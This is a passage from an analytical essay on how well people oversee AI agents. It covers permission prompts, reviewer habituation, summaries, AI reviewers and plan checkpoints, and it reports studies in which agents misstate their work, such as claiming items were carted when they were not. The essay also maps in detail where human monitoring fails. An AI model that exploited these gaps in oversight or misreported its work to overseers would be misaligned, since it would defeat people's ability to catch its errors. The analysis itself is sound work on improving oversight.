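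The next three minutes would probably find less. Rastogi and colleagues' first experiment suggests how quickly the gains can shrink. Fitting the earlier catch-rate formula to their figures for 10 and 25 seconds gives a τ of about 9 seconds and a ceiling of about 71%. On that curve, people catch 48% of the wrong predictions in the first 10 seconds, another 19% in the next 15, and only about 4% more if they are held for a full minute. This illustrates the formula but doesn't test it, because a curve with two adjustable numbers will fit any two such points. The experiment also concerned ten facts about a student, and the same curve for a large pull request would stretch over hours.

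A minimum review time helps most when reviewers now spend almost no time. Going from 1.2 seconds to ten minutes lets a reviewer read a claim, while going from 50 minutes to 60 may add nothing. A team that wants to know whether a minimum would help should first check how many of its reviews fall below the proposed limit, and by how much. If two-thirds already comply, as at Sawhney's hospital, the average review time will barely change.

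A review system should record more than minutes. In the luggage experiment, the program logged how much of each image people uncovered, so Rieger and colleagues could tell when someone had given up early. When no weapon was present, people with less time searched a smaller part of the image before declaring the bag safe, even though they moved the mouse faster. Code review software could log which files a reviewer opened and whether they ran the program. Opening a file doesn't prove that anyone read it, but the log would show if a reviewer spent half an hour on a pull request and approved it with ten of its twelve files unopened, which the review time alone wouldn't reveal.

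## Do reviewers stay alert over many approvals?

The machines in these experiments gave a wrong answer once every four or five cases. But a developer may approve hundreds of harmless commands before a bad one appears, and may grow less careful by then. A team that measures its reviewers' catch rate in the first ten minutes could then badly overestimate it for the rest of the day.

### One dangerous command per session

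Anthropic tested whether people stay alert to permission prompts when it was deciding whether to make auto mode, its automated check of agents' actions, the default. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

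Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it allowed. The rest of the table follows from those figures:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

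Testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they tended to miss the commands that auto mode also missed. Adding a tester's review to auto mode would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people rather than the same person over time. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who click fastest, and they might have approved the command at the start too. Anthropic's article doesn't say whether the vendor randomized when the command appeared or how many testers got past 50 prompts.

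Each tester was given only one dangerous command, so the 13.6% catch rate also doesn't show how much testers differ. Every tester might catch about one dangerous command in seven, or one tester in seven might catch nearly all of them and the rest almost none. In the second case, an employer could give the job to the careful people.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose. A developer whose own customer database was at risk would probably check more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual. Anthropic reports no reading times, so we can't tell whether the testers who refused had looked for longer. Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands. If they refused 13% of those too, they could hardly tell harmful commands from harmless ones.

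Even allowing for these doubts, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for the testers to have been reviewing carefully. But the experiment measures how people answer prompts in someone else's project, so we shouldn't treat 13.6% as the catch rate of human review in general.

### What a 97% approval rate adds

In real use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic had reported a rate of 93% in March 2026. Either rate could come from careful or careless reviewers.

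The experiment allows a rough estimate of how many bad commands users stop by refusing 3% of prompts. If one real command in 1,000 is bad and users catch 13.6% of the bad ones, as the testers did, they would refuse about 300 of 10,000 prompts, but only one or two of those refusals would stop one of the ten bad commands. The other refusals might still be useful, for instance because the user wanted the work done another way.

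Anthropic also reports that 62% of users have switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the prompts that still appear. If users have mostly turned off prompts for commands they consider routine, the remaining prompts should deserve a closer look than average, which makes the high approval rate a little more worrying.

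### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

People who review finished code also approve more of it as they go on. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests written by agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin. Their 11,429 reviews date from 2025 and come from public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Yu and colleagues sorted the reviews by how many the reviewer had already done and divided them into tenths:

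| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

These approval rates look low next to 97% because in more than half of the reviews, the reviewer only commented, without approving the code or requesting changes. Comments per review fell by 22%. Only 52% of reviewers approved more in the second half of their reviews than in the first, while 28% approved less and 20% didn't change.

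This pattern could come from habituation, in which reviewers pay less attention as the same kind of request keeps coming. It could also come from justified trust, if the agents' code had improved and more of it deserved approval.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation over growing trust as the explanation for rising approval rates, mainly because reviewers who approved more also commented less. Those whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those with steady approval rates wrote about as many as before. Yu and colleagues argue that if reviewers had only come to trust the agents more, they would have approved more work but inspected it just as thoroughly.

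But comments are a poor measure of inspection. Reviewers often comment because they have found a fault, so a reviewer who reads just as carefully but finds fewer faults will also approve more and comment less. Yu and colleagues note that the main agents they analysed received updates during 2025, and they did not measure the code's quality.

They did rule out some simpler explanations. Later pull requests weren't noticeably smaller than earlier ones, and reviewers didn't become more lenient with everyone. In the same projects, the approval rate for agents' pull requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while the rate for human-written ones fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. This pattern is equally consistent with reviewers getting used to agents and with agents getting better.

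To separate the effect of reviewers' experience from that of the agents' improvement, Yu and colleagues modelled each reviewer's approvals using both the date and the number of reviews done so far. They found that experience mattered more than the date. This is some evidence that the agents' improvement isn't the whole explanation, but it isn't strong, because a reviewer's experience grows only as the date advances, and the median reviewer had done just 17 reviews, which is little data for telling the effects apart. Experience could also improve the code, if reviewers learn which tasks to give an agent and how to describe them.

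The 400 reviewers became more willing to approve and wrote less criticism, but nobody knows whether they also caught a smaller share of faults. A team could test this by planting similar faults early and late in each reviewer's run of pull requests. If the reviewers' trust is justified, they would catch as many of the late faults as the early ones.

### Waiting time and review time

Yu and colleagues also found that the median time between a pull request's opening and its review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second half. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8% between the same halves, a smaller change than between the first and last tenths because each half averages over more reviews.

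Waiting time is a poor measure of review time because nobody is looking at the code for almost all of it. If the active review takes 12 minutes, it makes up 5% of a 3.9-hour wait and 1.5% of a 13.5-hour one, and cutting it to 2 minutes would hardly change either total. The longer wait therefore doesn't show that experienced reviewers spend three and a half times as long on each pull request, which would be the opposite of habituation.

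Yu and colleagues suspect that reviewers had a growing backlog, put off the agents' routine pull requests, and then spent less time inspecting them. This is plausible, but they didn't record active review times, so the shorter inspection is a guess based on the drop in comments.

### Attention on a long watch

Psychologists began studying fading attention during the Second World War, when British airborne radar operators missed more German submarines the longer they had been on watch. The Royal Air Force asked for an explanation, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory test. In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes how people watched a pointer move one step a second around a blank dial and reported whenever it skipped a step. It skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in 100 movements.

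*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter published by the US National Academies, reports that people's accuracy at detecting signals fell by about 10% in the first half hour of a two-hour session and then more slowly. A half-hour break restored it completely. In one version of the experiment, Mackworth told people to expect more signals while an aircraft on a second display was in a danger zone, but the warning didn't help. Telling reviewers that the next hour is important may not help either.

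Later research found that most of the decline happens within 20 to 35 minutes. People also detect fewer signals when harmless events come faster, even if the share of events that matter stays the same. An agent that asks for permission twice as often could therefore lead its user to catch a smaller share of its mistakes, even if it is equally reliable. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes an experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline.

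Researchers still disagree about what declines. *Sensitivity* is how well a person can tell a signal from a harmless event. The *criterion* is how much evidence they want before they report a signal. Many studies found that sensitivity held steady while people set a stricter criterion, perhaps because they had learned how rare the signals were. Others found that sensitivity fell. Klein and Feltmate add that people may stop looking for a while, for example because they are daydreaming.

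An employer would need to respond differently to a reviewer who requires strong evidence before refusing a command and one who has stopped looking. The first notices that a command looks odd but lets it go, and clearer rules about what to refuse might help. The second needs a break or other work.

Mackworth's signals disappeared at once, but a permission prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction between these experiments and medical screening, where an image remains visible until the doctor moves on. Mackworth's results therefore apply best to someone watching an agent work live. They explain less well why testers approved a dangerous command that was still on the screen.

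### Complacency about steady automation

Developers often answer permission prompts while doing something else, much as pilots supervise automated systems while flying. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) reports a study of this kind of supervision with 24 adults on a simple flight simulator. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while a computer watched four gauges and corrected faults. The researchers told them the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to correct any fault it missed.

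Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. For half of the participants, the computer caught the same number in every block, 14 for some and 9 for others. For the other half, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next.

People soon caught more than 80% of the faults the computer missed when its reliability varied, but their catch rate stayed low when its reliability was constant. Whether the computer consistently corrected 14 faults or 9 made no significant difference, which surprised the researchers. In the last 20 minutes, the computer stopped correcting faults altogether. People used to constant reliability then caught more than before, but they still did worse than those used to variable reliability.

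*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people. People became complacent after about 20 minutes under automation, but only when they had other tasks. Those who only monitored the gauges detected failures very efficiently, regardless of the automation's pattern of reliability.

A developer who answers an agent's prompts in the middle of other work, when the agent performs much the same every day, is in the same position as the complacent group. A reviewer with time set aside for reviewing may do much better. But the computer in these experiments missed at least two faults every ten minutes, which regularly reminded people that it could fail. Users of a good agent might go weeks without such a reminder.

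### Missing what is rare

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a 2005 study in which the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues varied how often a target appeared in a visual search. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the searches did.

Experts doing real work have the same problem. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service. They spread the cases over nine months so that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the cases showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much larger share of the cancers in everyday work than in that session. The added cases were in effect seeded errors, and they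 revealed a weakness that the later session alone would not have shown.

The rarest targets are the hardest to find. In a baggage-screening game, players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The original article, *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), reports that detection followed the logarithm of frequency. On such a curve, each tenfold drop in frequency lowers the detection rate by about the same number of percentage points.

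The players looked for common and rare items in the same game, so general tiredness can't explain why they did so much worse on the rare ones. A code reviewer could likewise be alert to the mistakes an agent makes every week and miss a kind it has never made before.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much stronger evidence before reporting one, but their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets didn't reliably change. The shift in how much evidence they required was about as large in professionals as in novices. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, possibly because some studies with weaker results were never published, so the average shift is probably somewhat exaggerated.

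The shift was larger when people learned after every item whether they had been right. If this carries over to agents, permission prompts would encourage the shift, because each approved command that runs without a problem gives the user one more reason to expect that the next one will be fine.

### Why better agents are harder to check

A stricter criterion can be a sensible response to rarity. Let *b* be the base rate, *k* the cost of refusing a good item and *L* the loss from approving a bad one. To keep the total cost as low as possible, a reviewer should refuse an item when

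$$\frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{bad})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{good})} > \frac{1-b}{b} \cdot \frac{k}{L}$$

The left side measures how much more likely the reviewer would be to see this evidence if the item were bad than if it were good. As *b* falls, the right side grows, so the reviewer needs stronger evidence to justify refusing it.

To see how much this matters, suppose that approving a bad item costs 100 times as much as refusing a good one. Suppose also that good and bad items both vary in how suspicious they look, following bell curves of equal width whose averages lie three standard deviations apart. A reviewer who follows the rule perfectly then gets these results:

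| Base rate | Bad items refused | Good items refused | Bad items approved per 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 24% | 106 |
| 1% | 93% | 6.7% | 66 |
| 0.1% | 77% | 1.2% | 23 |
| 0.01% | 49% | 0.1% | 5 |

The reviewer never gets tired and is equally good at telling bad items from good ones in every row. Yet at the lowest base rate they approve slightly more than half of the bad items, so their approval fails the detection test. Real reviewers probably do worse, because people who expect to find nothing may also stop searching sooner.

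Better agents still make the work safer overall, since far fewer bad items get through in the last row than in the first. But a thousandfold improvement in the agent reduces bad approvals only about twentyfold. If the company responds by giving the agent twenty times as much work, it will have about as many bad approvals as before. It could suffer more damage if it also trusts the agent with more important systems.

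Yu and colleagues suggest checking the work of reviewers with long runs of approvals, but careful reviewers will also have long runs if the agent is reliable. A reviewer who refuses 3% of permission prompts at random has a 22% chance of approving all 50 prompts in a given batch.

The evidence on whether making people slow down helps is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven ways to reduce misses of rare targets, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was adding short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, and this also caused more false alarms. However, Caruso and colleagues cite other research in which a forced delay did reduce the shift in criterion.

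Seeded errors could serve the same purpose as those bursts. If one item in 1,000 is bad, planting about nine more per 1,000 raises the base rate reviewers see to 1%. If they then behave as in the 1% row of the table, they will refuse 93% of bad items instead of 77%. But they will also refuse 6.7% of good items instead of 1.2%, or more than 300 extra false alarms for each additional bad item they stop. That would do more harm than good if, as assumed, a missed item is only 100 times as harmful as a false alarm.

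Planting errors makes more sense if reviewers have come to demand more evidence of a fault than the rule justifies, or have stopped reading. Both are likely among people who approve six out of seven dangerous commands. The baggage game suggests that the planted errors would also have to resemble the faults the team fears most, because players who were good at finding common items still missed the rarest ones.

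## Can summaries and AI reviewers save time without hiding errors?

Planted errors may keep reviewers alert, but they also give reviewers more to read. A summary of the agent's work can reduce the reading, as can an AI reviewer that points out possible faults and leaves the decision to a person. Both save time only if the reviewer can skip some of the work, and the error may be in the part they skip.

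### What people miss in a full log

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies on this question, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could read the agent's full log, which included its plan, a description of every action and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of day tickets. Of 12 finished attempts, 10 ended in a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the right answer.

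In another task, the participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart on the screen held only two. Another participant said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent was taking its aquarium prices from an unofficial website.

These results make it doubtful that a complete log is enough, though they don't measure how often people catch errors, because a person can spot an error and still be unable to correct it. Most of a log is also irrelevant to the answer. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 runs by web agents and found that an average run had about 12 steps, only 3 of which contained evidence for the result.

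### Three shorter displays

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues prepared three kinds of summary by hand. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps. Another was a short text with citations that opened the relevant screenshots. The third listed the assumptions the agent had made and the task's requirements, marking the requirements it had met. Participants could still open the full log. With each display, they judged three finished answers, two of which were wrong.

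| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Average time on a wrong answer | Wrong answers recognised per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 427 seconds | 3.3 |
| Cited evidence | 52% | 294 seconds | 6.4 |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 542 seconds | 4.3 |

The last column divides the share recognised by the time taken. Reviewers recognised the largest share with the list of requirements and assumptions, but it took them the longest, so a reviewer with a fixed number of hours might catch more errors with citations. The list would be the better choice when a missed error would do serious harm.

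The evidence for this ranking is weak, though. Each display came with different tasks, so the flowchart may have had harder ones. The times include participants thinking aloud. The gap between 39% and 65% is 6 judgements out of 23.

### Why a reasonable process is convincing

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One found the steps "logical", and another thought they might have followed a similar process themselves. The flowchart probably encouraged this reasoning, because it showed sensible steps but not how well the agent had carried them out.

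A sensible process is weak evidence because wrong answers usually have one too. If *R* means that the process looks reasonable, then

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid R)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid R)} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(R \mid \text{right})}{P(R \mid \text{wrong})}$$

Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time, and its process looks reasonable for 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. Seeing a reasonable process should raise the reviewer's confidence from 80% to only 81%. If the reviewer instead opens the ticket page and the price matches the agent's answer, which happens for 95% of right answers but only 10% of wrong ones, confidence should rise from 80% to 97%.

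As agents get better at planning, more of their remaining errors will probably come with a sensible plan, so the plan will be even less useful for detecting errors. Hiding the process isn't a good solution either, because participants also used it to find errors, such as when the agent skipped a step they would have taken. Some felt lost when a summary left the process out.

### Faster and more confident

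The third study compared the original log with an improved display that added a list of requirements and assumptions, each linked to the matching parts of the log and screenshots. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a question mark as unknown and a red cross as contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. They had a soft limit of five minutes per answer and could search the web.

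| | Original log | Improved display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Average time | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the first two rows are derived from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report. Participants caught the same number of wrong answers with either display. Accuracy rose only because they no longer rejected two right answers. They caught errors in about 230 seconds instead of 271, but those who missed an error were more confident in their mistake.

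The green ticks may have contributed to the problem. The researchers prepared the display by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a tick.

With 24 judgements of wrong answers per display, the study could have missed a rise or fall of more than 25 percentage points in the true catch rate. Reliably detecting a rise from 54% to 64% would take about 375 such judgements per display. The effect on confidence is also uncertain, since its 95% interval only just excludes zero. Studies this small are good for uncovering mistakes people make, such as trusting a sensible process, but they can't establish that a display has no effect or which of three displays is best.

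Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with 14 other people, which makes the rise in confidence more believable. Their system, HANSEL, picks out the web pages the agent relied on and opens them live, with the agent's searches and filters still in place. When participants reached the right answer, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 with only source links and the log. When the agent was wrong, they found the right answer in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Average confidence over all answers rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7 with HANSEL.

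HANSEL saved over a fifth of the time with no visible loss of accuracy. But a researcher was watching the participants, who had been told to submit correct answers. In ordinary use, the extra confidence might lead people to stop checking sooner. Speed alone is also a poor measure of a display. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about agents' logs 38% faster with a better display, but answering a set question is easier than noticing an error that nobody has mentioned.

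### An AI reviewer on GitHub

When an agent writes code, an AI reviewer can read all of it and comment before a person decides whether to approve it. GitHub introduced one, Copilot Reviewer, in February 2025. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) tracked maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project, from March 2024 to February 2026. It compared 689 who began using Copilot Reviewer with 1,902 who did not.

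Maintainers who adopted Copilot then handled about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more review comments on each. Some of the extra comments may be Copilot's own, but the maintainer still has to read them. To keep total review time the same, a maintainer with 10% more pull requests has to spend about 9% less time on each. Xu and colleagues can't tell whether that happened, because they measured the time until a pull request was merged, which is mostly waiting.

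People's pull requests merged slightly faster when Copilot had reviewed them. At any given moment, they were about 4% more likely to merge than pull requests Copilot had not reviewed. By the same measure, reviewed pull requests from automated accounts were 21.5% less likely to merge. This figure is hard to interpret because the comparison group included people's pull requests, and automated ones may merge more slowly with or without Copilot. Most of these accounts also follow fixed rules, for instance to update a software library. Accounts run by AI agents produced only 1.7% of the pull requests.

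Copilot's speed advantage was smaller for larger pull requests, which have the most to read. Maintainers also chose whether to use it, and those who did may have been expecting more work. Most importantly, nobody counted the faults that got through, so faster merging could mean either that reviewers settled their doubts sooner or that they had fewer doubts than they should have.

According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes that AI reviewers suggested and 56.5% of those that human reviewers suggested. This means they had to consider about six AI suggestions for each one they used, compared with fewer than two from human reviewers. Some of the rejected suggestions were probably correct but too minor to bother with.

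### Do AI critics help people catch more?

An early experiment by OpenAI was encouraging. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to find faults in code written by ChatGPT. Paid programmers inserted subtle bugs into the code, and others reviewed it, some starting from CriticGPT's comments. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than reviewers working alone, even though the reviewers took a median of about 50 minutes per item. This was partly because the reviewers didn't know the software libraries involved, and more reading time wouldn't have fixed that.

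Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more comprehensive reviews than those working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did. But their reviews were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's, so the people contributed mainly by removing false alarms. The code was also short, unlike the large pull requests that agents now produce.

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports a less encouraging experiment, in which 29 professional developers looked for planted faults in small programs. Some worked alone, and others started from a review by ChatGPT. Both groups identified a median of 50% of the faults. Those with ChatGPT's review took 56 minutes on average and the others took 42, though the difference was not statistically significant.

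ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the faults on average. If developers given these reviews kept all of those faults, they found only about one in seven of the rest themselves, or 8% of all faults, whereas developers working alone found half of all faults. The faults ChatGPT missed may have been harder to find. But developers also concentrated on the lines it had commented on, which suggests that its review narrowed their search. The article recommends showing an AI review only after the person has finished their own, which improves coverage but saves no time.

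A third group received a review that they believed an AI had written and that named every planted fault. They usually reported all the faults but still took 57 minutes on average. Even a perfect list of faults saves little time if the reviewer has to check every item.

Today's AI reviewers are far better at finding faults than earlier ones. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), they accepted only about 1% of buggy benchmark programs, but they rejected 14% to 16% of sound ones when they had to explain their verdicts. If one program in 100 is buggy and the false rejection rate is 16%, a person who checks the rejections will see about 16 false alarms for each real fault.

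A person in that position can easily make the catch rate worse. If the AI flags a share *q* of the faults, the person accepts a share *v* of its correct warnings, and the person finds a share *h* of the faults it missed, then

$$\text{combined catch rate} = qv + (1-q)h$$

With *q* at 99%, a reviewer who wrongly dismisses one correct warning in ten and finds half of the faults the AI missed lowers the catch rate to about 90%. The reviewer is still useful for clearing false alarms and for noticing kinds of problems the benchmark doesn't contain. To clear false alarms well, they need warnings they can check quickly, such as ones that name the faulty line or propose a fix they can run against the tests.

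Evidence that people can check for themselves also seems safer than an AI's verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether sentences written by an AI were factually accurate, and compared nine forms of help from a second AI. The main results cover 280 sentences about which the second AI was unsure. With no help, people judged 71.3% of the sentences correctly where the second AI was right and 61.5% where it was wrong. Search results and quotations from sources raised these figures to 79.3% and 64.0%, though the second rise could be due to chance. Adding the second AI's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to as much as 86% where it was right, but where it was wrong, people did significantly worse than with no help.

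In a later round, the same pool of people had more practice and were more accurate without help. The quotations no longer made a measurable difference, and the full output, with verdicts and confidence scores, now reduced accuracy. A company that tests review tools on beginners may therefore choose one that makes them less accurate a few months later.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar imbalance when people saw an AI's two best answers. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI got right but did not rise significantly on those it got wrong. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), some participants read an AI's arguments for both possible answers to a question. This helped when the AI's own answer was wrong, but not overall. In the paper's second study, people became more confident in an AI's answers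 after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Giving reviewers links to evidence therefore does not guarantee that they will look for anything that contradicts the agent.

### What a summary should show

A useful summary contains facts that would look different if the result were wrong. For the aquarium task, it might include these three items:

| Part of the summary | Example |
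|---|---|
| Assumption | The family does not live in Washington State, so resident prices do not apply |
| Not found | The agent found no youth ticket price and used an estimate |
| Evidence | A link to the official ticket page, with the date of the visit already selected |

In the first of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, only two of the 12 participants noticed the agent's assumption about where they lived, although any of them could have corrected it. In the second study, participants praised the listed assumptions, and some used them to find errors. One participant preferred the list of requirements because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the other displays conveyed unwarranted confidence.

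Links matter because errors often leave evidence that nobody acts on. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 72% of failed runs contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, or about 63% of all failures, no agent acted on it. A link to the whole log wouldn't solve this, since even AI auditors overlook evidence that is hard to find. In one test in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), the researchers changed an error rate in a report from 43% to 34%, and only 5 of 9 AI auditors noticed. The correct figure was in the output of a computer notebook, not in the main results table.

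A summary can also leave things out without showing that it has. HANSEL missed about 14% of the pages that people had marked as evidence. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, two participants became suspicious when a display listed few or no assumptions, because they couldn't tell whether the list was complete. Reviewers therefore still need the full log and a reason to open it. One possibility is to leave every requirement unticked until the reviewer has opened its evidence, so that a tick records a person's check instead of the agent's claim.

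## Do checkpoints and spot checks make better use of review time?

Reviewers can also save time by choosing when to review work and how much of it to review. At a checkpoint, the agent stops until someone has reviewed its work so far, which limits how long it can build on a mistake. In a spot check, someone reviews a sample of the work thoroughly instead of glancing at all of it.

### Why users reject so many plans

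The plan is the earliest possible checkpoint. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they review plans more closely. But the same gap would appear if users paid equal attention to both and found more to disagree with in plans. Suppose that, on a close reading, users would object to 65% of plans and 5% of permission prompts. If they rejected 60% of the items they would object to in each group, and nothing else, they would reject 39% of plans and 3% of prompts.

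Plans give people more to disagree with than a command to run the tests does, because they involve choices about scope, order and method. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes the browser agent that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied, and reports that seven of 12 test users edited plans before the agent started, usually to add their own preferences. That is a good use of a checkpoint, but a developer who rejects a plan because they prefer another software library may not have noticed that it also deletes a database. The 39% figure shows that people use plans to steer the agent, but not that they would catch a dangerous plan.

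### Can people spot a flawed plan?

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight. An agent wrote a plan for each task and then carried it out in a simulation. Three plans were correct and three had flaws. Some participants could edit the plans, and some could approve or correct each action as the agent worked. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

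The table covers the 127 people who saw the plans but could not edit them. The last column covers only the half who also could not correct the agent's actions.

| Task | Plan | People who distrusted the plan | Correct results with no user involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 16% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 16% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 6% | 44% |
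| Set alarms | Correct | 5% | 95% |
| Book flights | Correct | 14% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 19% | 6% |

On average across the tasks, people distrusted 13% of the flawed plans and 13% of the correct ones, so their distrust did not indicate which plans had flaws.

That result is a little unfair to the participants. The credit card plan usually worked despite its flaw, so trusting it was reasonable. The currency plan always failed because it put two transactions into one step, and this agent could take only one action per step. A tutorial had explained that rule, but a newcomer could easily overlook it. The agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is far weaker than today's models, so its plans were cruder than those a developer sees now. Subtler flaws would presumably be harder to spot.

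Letting people edit the plans didn't help overall. Of the 121 participants who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. The average quality of the plans fell slightly, from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7 on a five-point scale, mainly because people spoiled plans that had been correct. When the agent worked without further input, it set the alarms correctly for 95% of people who couldn't edit the plan and 75% of those who could. Editing fixed a few currency exchanges, raising the success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%. Across all six tasks, the agent got 54% of results right with no user involvement and 56% when people could edit the plan and correct its actions, but the difference was not significant.

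### What happens after the plan

For the trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but the agent then usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Reading the plan more carefully couldn't have exposed that error. When participants could check each step, the success rate rose from 6% to 23%.

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at one large technology company. Several assumed that if the plan was good, the agent's work would be good too. "I just look at the plan," one said. This is attractive because a plan takes minutes to read, while the code may take hours. Others were stricter, and one read and approved every line.

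Agents don't always keep to their plans, though. Magentic-UI's developers often found that it did more in a step than the step's description implied. It can also follow the plan and still get the wrong answer. For example, "Find the ticket prices" was a good step to approve, but Magentic-UI couldn't find the aquarium's youth ticket price and estimated one.

A well-timed hint can still improve the result a great deal. *Magentic-UI* reports another experiment on 162 test questions, in which a language model played the user. This simulated user had a human-written plan for solving each question, gave feedback on the agent's plan, and answered requests for help. The agent completed 30.3% of the tasks alone and 51.9% with the simulated user, although the agent asked for help in only 10% of them. But unlike a person approving an unfamiliar plan, the simulated user knew how to solve the problem,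 never got tired, and supplied the final answer itself in 18% of tasks when the agent gave none.

*Cocoa* (2024) tested checkpoints between the steps of a plan. Sixteen researchers used an agent to explore the literature on their own projects, once through an ordinary chat window and once through a document in which they could edit each step of the plan and its results. They edited 28 of the 86 steps. This is how they spent sessions of about 25 minutes:

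| Activity | Chat | Editable steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the agent's output | 54.1% | 33.6% |
| Correcting or adding to the output | 3.1% | 15.2% |
| Planning | 17.4% | 21.5% |
| Total | 74.6% | 70.3% |

Total time hardly changed, but people spent more of it correcting the agent and less reading. Two participants checked the agent's list of papers before letting it continue, and one explained that correcting an early step later would mean rerunning every step after it. But nobody counted the errors that people missed, and participants rated the two versions as equally useful. The drop in reading time could therefore mean that people found problems sooner or that they read less carefully.

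### How often to stop an agent

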